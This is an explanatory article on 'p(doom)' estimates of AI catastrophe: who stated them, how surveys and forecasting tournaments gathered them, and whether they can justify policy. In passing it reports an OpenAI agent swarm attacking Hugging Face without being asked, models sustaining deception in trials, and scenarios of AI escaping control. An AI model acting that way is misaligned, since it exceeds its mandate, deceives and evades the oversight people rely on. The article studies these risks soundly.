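# Using probability estimates of AI outcomes in policy choices

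## What the estimates are and how they entered policy debate

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to L'Express in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, the term dates from 2009, when a programmer in Boston used it, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later spread it. Researchers, executives and forecasters now publicly state estimates ranging from a fraction of one percent to 99.99%. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so the estimates cannot be based on how often it happens. Legislators and officials nevertheless hear these estimates cited as arguments for laws, budgets and treaties, and must decide how much weight to give them.

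### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's article *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he granted that the safety work at both companies was real but thought it too weak for the competitive pressure they faced. He said researchers who see the hazards keep working because they believe a rival would otherwise reach superintelligence first, and he did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

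Within a day, Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. MyJoyOnline reported that he called the risk from existing models low and was worried about systems that may soon be able to improve themselves.

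The 10% estimate is Hubinger's alone. Coxon's post, as quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), gives no number; he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Reports soon combined the two statements. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly credited the figure to Anthropic's head of alignment science but moved his deadline to 2030, and the L.A. Times wrote "this decade" in its summary of *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1% a year over the ten years Hubinger gave, but about 2.6% a year over the four years to 2030. A policymaker using the shorter deadline would think the annual risk was more than twice what Hubinger's estimate implied.

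More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed the difference this time to the warning's reach and the political moment. Critics saw the warning as marketing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, as Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop*. That is a reasonable defense for Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. In either case, a motive bears only on whether a speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be badly wrong about probabilities.

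The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that two things had convinced him. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason was a probability estimate, but Amodei had given one a year earlier. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and that he hated the term, according to Axios (2025) in *Amodei on AI*.

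President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, quotes his reasons, which were that the United States must stay ahead of China ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and that the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised the calls for a slowdown and spoke of "fear-mongering". In under a week, the debate had moved from how likely a catastrophe is to who, if anyone, may slow the companies down.

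### The numbers that public figures have given

Hubinger's figure is not unusual among those given by other well-known people, several of which appear in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Inc. Russia reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has since added dates to his estimate.

| Person | Stated figure | Event, as reported | Reported by |
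|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no deadline | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | above 95% | human extinction, no deadline | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no deadline | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and Tesla | about 20% | "doom", no deadline | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction, no deadline | Axios |
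| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 4% and 15% | catastrophic loss of control within one year and within three | Inc. Russia |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | none | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

The rows measure different outcomes. Things going "really, really badly" covers outcomes that most people would survive, and a loss of control need not end in extinction. Most of the figures have no date, so no observation could count against them until the outcome either happens or is clearly ruled out. Hinton, whose number journalists quote most, is also the most open about how speculative it is. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", and in a BBC interview he called 10% "not unreasonable" but doubted that anybody knows how to make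 a sensible estimate, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*.

### Three things a probability can be

A percentage can report a measured frequency. For example, statisticians calculate the odds of dying in a plane crash by dividing the number of fatal accidents by the number of flights, and they have more than a century of flying to draw on.

A probability can also be the output of a tested model. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has run a model of the atmosphere. Tomorrow happens only once, but anyone can check the model's record by seeing whether rain fell on about three in ten of the days for which it gave a 30% chance.

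The percentage can also express a degree of belief, called a subjective probability. A football fan who gives Arsenal a one in five chance of winning the Champions League is reporting how strongly they expect it, whether they know a great deal about football or nothing. Every figure in the table above is a subjective probability.

Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with the plane and weather examples and concludes that it is "a hunch with a percent sign" and therefore meaningless. The description is fair, but that does not make p(doom) meaningless, because degrees of belief can be better or worse informed. Hubinger, for example, sees models that the public has not seen. Axios' reporters called it reckless to ignore such people for that reason, though they conceded that outsiders cannot validate what these people say. Whether expert knowledge of AI extends to the risk of extinction is a separate question,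 and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say flatly that it does not.

A speaker may give a probability as a degree of belief, and the audience may mistake it for a frequency. Axios observed that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from aircraft, drugs and reactors, so they can take it as a safety warning. Most people would not board a plane if its maker's head of safety put the chance of disaster at 10%. They would be right to refuse even if the number were only a feeling, because they could take a later flight and would lose little by waiting. Trump and Amodei disagree about how much would be lost by waiting in the case of AI.

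### Randomness and ignorance

A decision-maker needs to know how much doubt comes from randomness and how much from ignorance, which even a careful degree of belief does not show. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines randomness as variation in the world itself, such as which face of a die lands upward, and ignorance as missing knowledge, such as not knowing what is on the faces.

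Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, combines the two in one die. A player has seen three of its six faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. Three questions about the next roll sound alike and have different answers:

- How confident does the evidence make the player that a star will come up? Only one face in six certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible faces has one, and if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the answer is 1/3.
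- How far is a star still possible? Two faces certainly have none, and the other four might, so the answer is 4/6.

Lohn takes his names for the first and last answers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning with incomplete evidence. The 1/6 is the Belief in a star, which is the weight of evidence for it. The 4/6 is its Plausibility, which is one minus the weight of evidence against it. The 3/6 gap between them is entirely due to ignorance, so the player can reduce it by looking at more faces. If the player turns up one more face, a blank lowers Plausibility to 3/6 and a star raises Belief to 2/6, so the gap shrinks by 1/6 either way. Once all six faces are visible, the three answers become the same number, and the only uncertainty left is randomness, which further inspection can't remove.

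The middle answer, 1/3, most resembles a p(doom), and it depends on an assumption about faces nobody has seen. Lohn argues that with AI, most of the die is hidden. Experimenters can find that a model keeps up a deception in 85% of trials, which describes randomness, and still not know when a deployed model would start to deceive or how society would respond. Cyber intrusions, by contrast, happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics.

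Lohn suspects that some of the public disagreement over p(doom) comes from imprecise wording, which may lead people to answer different questions. Two people with identical evidence could then give estimates of 17% and 67%. He does not claim that wording explains all of the disagreement, and he cites a study in which sceptical and concerned participants' estimates differed 250-fold. A gap that large probably includes real disagreement about what remains unknown about AI.

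Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He has an interest in saying so, because he heads a company that justifies its existence by saying it builds AI carefully, but the point holds regardless of who makes it. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and expects them to act. Her overall p(doom) may be near 5%, which a reader could take as a reason to do nothing. The useful figure for a policy choice is the difference between the two conditional estimates, which a single p(doom) does not give.

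### What people use the numbers for

Many forecasts are not made to inform decisions. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the ordinary purposes of forecasting. In policy, a probability estimate can be used to draw attention to a danger, rank it against others, set a budget or justify a restriction, and it must meet very different standards for each use.

Drawing attention to a danger requires the least from an estimate, and may not require a number at all. Coxon's post, which had none, passed 115 million views, while MyJoyOnline reported 9.6 million for Hubinger's. But Harford complains that people absorbed in AI stop thinking about nuclear war and pandemics. An official can rank dangers by likelihood without knowing the probability of each. LeCun's remark comparing AI with nuclear war gives no figure, but someone who accepted it would know which of the two to work on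 first, at least if they were equally bad and equally preventable.

Setting a budget also requires knowing how large the estimate is. If an agency spends in proportion to risk and would spend $1 million on a danger at 0.1%, it would spend $250 million at 25%. Lohn's two groups therefore could not arrive at a common budget this way. Restrictions require still more justification, because they bind people who do not share the estimate and who may lose income or go without a medicine because of the delay. Those people can fairly ask what the estimate is based on. Hubinger offered a personal view, and the public basis for it is mainly his position and reputation.

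Even an accurate estimate would not be enough to choose a policy. Harford retells the case of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast world demand for computing power. Their total may have been right, but they had not asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. A p(doom) similarly combines different risks into one number. A ten percent risk that comes mostly from terrorists with engineered viruses calls for different precautions from one that comes mostly from AI systems escaping their developers' control.

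### Two ways to reach a policy

One approach derives policy from an estimate. The analyst defines the event, estimates its probability, multiplies that by the loss, and compares the result with the cost of a precaution. This requires evidence that the estimate is accurate enough for the decision, and evidence of how much the precaution would reduce the probability. Extinction leaves no record to check the estimate against, so the evidence has to be indirect. It can come from the same forecasters' accuracy on other questions, or from the frequency of smaller AI disasters, which Harford thinks might help in estimating the likelihood of larger ones.

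The institution-centred approach builds bodies, rules and agreements that can act under many estimates, without first settling which estimate is right. It needs different evidence, such as whether comparable institutions have changed what governments and companies do, and whether verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, would catch a cheat. It also needs evidence on whether the body could act in time and what drawbacks it would have if the danger turned out to be small. Past cases provide some evidence on most of these questions, although they concern other technologies.

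People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe sometimes agree about the institutions needed to govern it. A GZERO Media commentator answers "not really" to the question of whether AI could kill everyone, but still wants an independent international body for AI, modeled on a central bank. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that governments should deal with the misuse of AI by states and criminals. According to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*, former Vice President Kamala Harris called for a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China.

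People who agree that an oversight body should exist may still disagree about what it should do. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times that "we need to stop AI now", and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The GZERO Media commentator would probably not want a central bank for AI to start with either measure. The case for such a body also still depends partly on probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of every serious AI disaster at zero has no reason to pay for inspectors, and someone who agrees with Trump that falling behind China is the greater danger has a reason to oppose them. But supporters need to agree only that the chance of disaster is too large to ignore, which people who put it at 1% and at 25% can both accept.

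In practice the two approaches mix. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reported. The estimate helped him warn of the danger, but the parties to such a treaty would need some way to check on one another regardless of whether the true figure was 1% or 10%.

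## Stating the outcome and gathering the estimates

An estimate of AI risk has a clear meaning only if its author specifies the event, the deadline and any conditions. Most public estimates leave out at least one of these. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates, all from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The numbers alone do not show who is the most pessimistic, because Irving may be thinking of centuries and Williams may expect regulation, in which case his overall estimate could be lower than Hubinger's.

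### The event

Researchers use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use it for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which civilisation could recover. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a market crash that killed nobody could count. They acknowledge that their criteria may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

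Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about human extinction together with permanent disempowerment, meaning a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Respondents disagree about what counts as disempowerment. In a February 2026 survey of people who lead work on existential risk, one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, so the two could give very different answers even if they expected the same future.

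One person's estimate can differ several-fold depending on how the outcome is defined. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems take control from people, and a 25% chance that everyone dies if they do. A journalist could accurately report her p(doom) as 35% if "doom" means losing control, or about 9% if it means extinction.

Some estimates for different events can still be compared. Anything that kills everyone also kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability. An event also cannot be more likely by 2036 than by 2050. If Ann gives a higher probability to extinction by 2036 than Bob gives to the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, they disagree, even though their estimates are for different events. Disempowerment doesn't fit this ordering, because people could lose control of their future without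 anybody dying.

### The deadline

If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years corresponds to an annual risk of

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

A 10% probability within ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of about 1.05%, because the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. A 10% probability by 2100, which is 74 years after 2026, is equivalent to about 0.14% a year. Two people who both say "ten percent" can therefore mean risks for next year that differ by a factor of about seven. Williams' estimate of 70% within three years, which is conditional on nobody intervening, comes to about 33% a year.

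The formula puts figures on a common scale, but it is a poor guide to when the danger will come, because it assumes a constant risk and few forecasters think the risk is constant. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (forecasters chosen for their measured accuracy on earlier, mostly geopolitical questions) gave median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI of 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. A constant risk that reached 0.38% by 2100 would already have reached about 0.04% by 2030, roughly 400 times their median for that date. The AI experts' medians for the same three dates were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

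Subtracting one median from the next gives only a rough estimate of the risk in each period, but it suggests that the groups also disagreed about timing. The experts' medians imply an annual risk of about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.04% afterwards. The superforecasters' medians imply an annual risk more than four times as high after 2050 as in the two decades before. An official deciding on a law for the next five years needs an estimate for that period, and cannot work it out from a figure for 2100.

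### The condition

Some survey questions are conditional on advanced AI existing. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers judged the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction, was 5%. If a respondent gave that answer but thought HLMI had only an even chance of ever arriving, their estimate of the overall risk from it was 2.5%, and quoting 5% as their p(doom) would double it.

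Other estimates depend on what governments will do, and the people giving them usually don't say what they assume about this. A reader of a newsletter by the political commentator Hanania wrote that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology, so it would be a mistake to argue from their low estimates that regulation is unnecessary.

A forecaster's overall estimate is an average over policies:

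overall risk = q × (risk with the policy) + (1 − q) × (risk without it),

where q is the chance that governments adopt the policy. Take the researcher from the previous section who puts the risk at 5% if governments act and 30% if they don't, and let her be 90% sure that they will act. Her overall estimate is 7.5%. A colleague who thinks policy makes no difference might also say 7.5%. By her lights the policy removes 25 percentage points of risk, and by his it removes none. A legislator who cites her 7.5% as a reason to vote against the policy is relying on her expectation that it will pass.

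A high risk estimate alone is also a poor argument for a policy. Someone who puts the risk at 50% with a treaty and 51% without one has a high p(doom) but little reason to want the treaty. Standard surveys don't include questions about either of these conditional estimates.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts judged each risk for the five years to late 2030 under two scenarios: one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific precautions, and one in which they take "pragmatic mitigations". Without new precautions, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, broadly defined. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities,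 weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The fall from 18 risks to five shows only how many dropped below the 10% line, which Saeri and colleagues call a descriptive reference level. A drop from 11% to 9% counts the same as a drop from 11% to 6%, and all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with precautions. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. Because the precautions were assessed as a bundle, the study can't show legislators what any one law would achieve. It does show that experts can answer the two-part question, and that most of this panel thought precautions would help.

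### What published AI researchers answered

Katja Grace leads the longest-running series of surveys, which began in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which dates from December 2024 and whose results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the method. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

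The main question was how likely AI advances are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline and no condition on policy. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to a chart that Hanania reproduced. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and puts the number of answers at 1,489, which is the total across three versions of the question.

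*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% among the 2,778 researchers surveyed a year earlier. Researchers became more worried between the two surveys, but by much less than the doubling of the median to 10% suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median rose more because people like round numbers, so it jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of respondents say "10% or more". According to AI Impacts, that share was between a third and a half in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% in December 2024.

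The median was fairly stable across different wordings of the question. In 2023 the team used four versions, one of which asked only about the next 100 years. Three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A 100-year limit should lower an estimate at least a little, because some of the risk must fall later. The limit barely moved the median, which suggests that respondents were expressing a general level of concern and that few were calculating a risk over time. This is another reason not to turn these answers into annual rates.

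By contrast, wording changed the timeline estimates by decades. The December 2024 respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, but an even chance that machines could automate every occupation only by 2098. Yet a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. The gap between the two dates is 56 years, and in the 2023 round it was 69. No comparable test exists for the extinction question, such as asking it without the word "disempowerment".

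The estimates also depend on who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. The survey team thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its list. The direction of the combined error is unclear, but a public event at Harvard shows how large the effect of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the same question was 50.5% before the event began. The Harvard version also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which invites people to imagine AI without restraints, so the audience's views explain only part of the difference from the survey's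 result.

The same researchers disagreed about policy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Of the scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information worried the most people, with 83% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Portfolio points out that this does not contradict the 10% median. A person can give a disaster a one in ten chance and still be mainly concerned about something else.

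### What forecasters answered

The Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best-known attempt to get experts and trained forecasters to answer the same questions. Participants received background material and earlier estimates, and debated before giving a final answer. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. Members of the public gave 2%.

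The answers behind these medians vary enormously. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from superforecasters and experts combined ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Even among superforecasters, the highest answer was around 100 billion times the lowest. An average can't represent answers this far apart, and a section below discusses the problem of combining them.

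A side experiment on the public showed how much estimates of very small probabilities can depend on how the question is asked. When the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for the same probability as odds, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of more than a million. Experts are presumably less suggestible, but the result makes it hard to put much weight on the difference between, say, 0.03% and 0.003% in anyone's estimates.

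The tournament's organisers now run a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months. Its forecasts about AI progress have dates and definite outcomes, so they can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the wave of April and May 2026. One question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the research group METR. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters therefore expected faster progress on this measure than experts did. They gave their 0.38% estimate in 2022, when they were sceptical that very capable AI would arrive soon. It predates the AI systems of the past four years, so it is a poor guide to what they would say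 now.

In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polling the best available attempt to answer the question. The article says AI will "probably not" kill us all, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

For one of the panel's early results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario for AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. The exact question was lost in the headline, and readers took the figure to be the chance that progress by 2030 would be rapid. But a panelist could be nearly certain that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism, the institute restored the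 original wording, according to a note attached to its *Introducing LEAP*.

Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research led to the idea of superforecasters, is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI systems to forecast disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that AIRO's estimated chance of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Its estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%.

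Hubinger puts the chance that everyone will die by about 2036 at more than 10%. AIRO's forecasts put the chance of a far smaller disaster by about 2050 at less than 5%. Because a disaster that killed everyone would also count as the smaller one, better definitions could not reconcile these estimates. At least one of the two forecasters must be wrong about the world or have used the evidence badly. AIRO's thousand-death forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked fairly soon. The next section considers whether accuracy on small disasters carries over to large ones.

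### Safety leaders and language models

The February 2026 survey went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

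Unlike the researchers' surveys, this question does not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of the risk to effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so reporting the 25% as a p(doom) from AI would be slightly wrong. The selection of respondents is a bigger problem. Nobody at the summit gave less than 5%, while a quarter of the researchers in December 2024 gave 1% or less. People who think the danger is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it. Critics also complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them essays by prominent members of the same circle to read. The organisers accepted some of this, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much. The figure is good evidence of what this group believes, but much weaker evidence of what an informed person chosen at random would believe.

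A similar bias affects the interviews with AI company staff (described by SMARTmania) that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, safety teams are overrepresented, and Palisade says the sample is not representative. Irving's 50% comes from these interviews, as does an estimate of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own number absurdly high.

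Language models gave the most uniform answers of all. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question, word for word, on 6 November 2026. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

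Anyone who asks several chatbots for a second opinion will therefore find that they agree, but the chatbots were trained on much the same text. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The match between the models' answers and the researchers' newest median may be a coincidence, since half the models came out before March 2026 and those survey results appeared in September. Hinton's often-quoted estimate of 10–20% had been circulating for much longer.

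Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as models repeating what people have written. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one at $16. Price is a rough proxy for ability, and Kauk treats the link between price and estimates as only an association. Longer reasoning barely changed the best guess but raised the upper end of the stated range. Neither finding shows that the models' estimates are informative about the danger. A policymaker should count the 241 answers as, at most, one summary of what people have already written.

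### Estimates of very good outcomes

Nearly all of these exercises cover only disaster, and subtracting the chance of disaster from 100% doesn't give the chance of great benefit. If someone puts existential catastrophe at 10%, the other 90% also includes futures in which AI proves mildly useful, disappoints, or does serious harm that people survive. Another of Hanania's readers thought that in most of the safe futures AI never becomes superhuman, and so doesn't cure all diseases either.

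The main exception is a question from the AI Impacts series. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. The 2016 medians were:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% |

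The medians add up to 80% rather than 100% because each comes from a different person's answer. In 2016, researchers' median probability for an extremely good outcome was four times their median for an extremely bad one. The median for the extremely bad outcome was still 5% six years later, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

Many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI, so reporters who sort them into optimists and doomers misdescribe them. In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts found that 68% of participants thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those participants still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

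"Extremely good" is much vaguer than "extinction". One respondent may have in mind the end of disease while another thinks of faster economic growth. The phrase also has no deadline or measure, so nobody will ever be able to say whether the 20% was right. Forecasts of particular achievements can be checked, but they are much narrower. In a 2025 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, one quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. Experts can evidently disagree about benefits almost as widely as about dangers.

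Opinion polls measure the share of people who hold a view, not the probability of an outcome. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of American adults. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. That 9.7% is not the chance of an extremely negative effect. Even if every respondent in a poll expected a good result, each could still see a 30% risk of a terrible one.

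None of these surveys includes a question about how a given policy would change the chance of the benefits, or how long it would delay them. Someone weighing a slowdown needs those estimates as much as the corresponding ones for catastrophe. The economic models described in a later section have to use assumed values instead.

### Which figures can be compared

A difference between two rows of the table below reflects a difference of opinion only if both rows have the same event, deadline and condition, or if one row's event includes the other's.

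| Exercise | Who answered | Event, deadline and condition | Result | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts series, 2016 | 352 researchers | "Extremely good" long-run effect, if HLMI exists; no deadline | Median 20% | The 5% for "extremely bad" in the same survey |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters; 29 AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians 0.38% and 3% | Each other; as history, with later figures for extinction |
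| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI; no deadline or policy condition | Median 5%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% | The December 2024 round and the language models |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 researchers, three wordings | As in 2023 | Median 10%, middle half from 1% to 25% | The 2023 round and the language models |
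| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, by late 2030; no new precautions | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more | The same panel's answers with precautions (five of 24) |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, middle half from 14% to 50% | The researchers' surveys, loosely: it has a deadline and includes other causes |
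| AIRO, 2026, as Harford reports it | AI forecasting systems | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | Below 0.5% by 2030, below 5% by 2050 | The 2026 expert-panel question on the same event; any extinction figure with the same or an earlier deadline |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | As in the 2023 survey | Median 10%, middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% | Both researcher surveys in wording, but not as independent evidence |

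## Judging whether an estimate can justify a public policy

A forecaster can state the event, the deadline and the condition exactly and still have no good grounds for the number. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that every estimate of existential risk from AI lacks such grounds. They republished the essay in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the ones they had criticised. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of these estimates, but not to companies and academics using them, or in principle to giving unique events a probability.

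They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model, or a record of accurate forecasts. Without any of these, the estimate is a guess, and a state owes the people it restricts a better justification.

### Past cases and the asteroid comparison

Most risk estimates come from a reference class, the set of past cases an analyst uses to estimate how often something happens. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but switching between two sensible classes might change a driver's estimated risk by only about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, the proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to show whether anyone will build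 superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Tetlock has defended using reference classes for events that look unique. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unusual than the Greek case.

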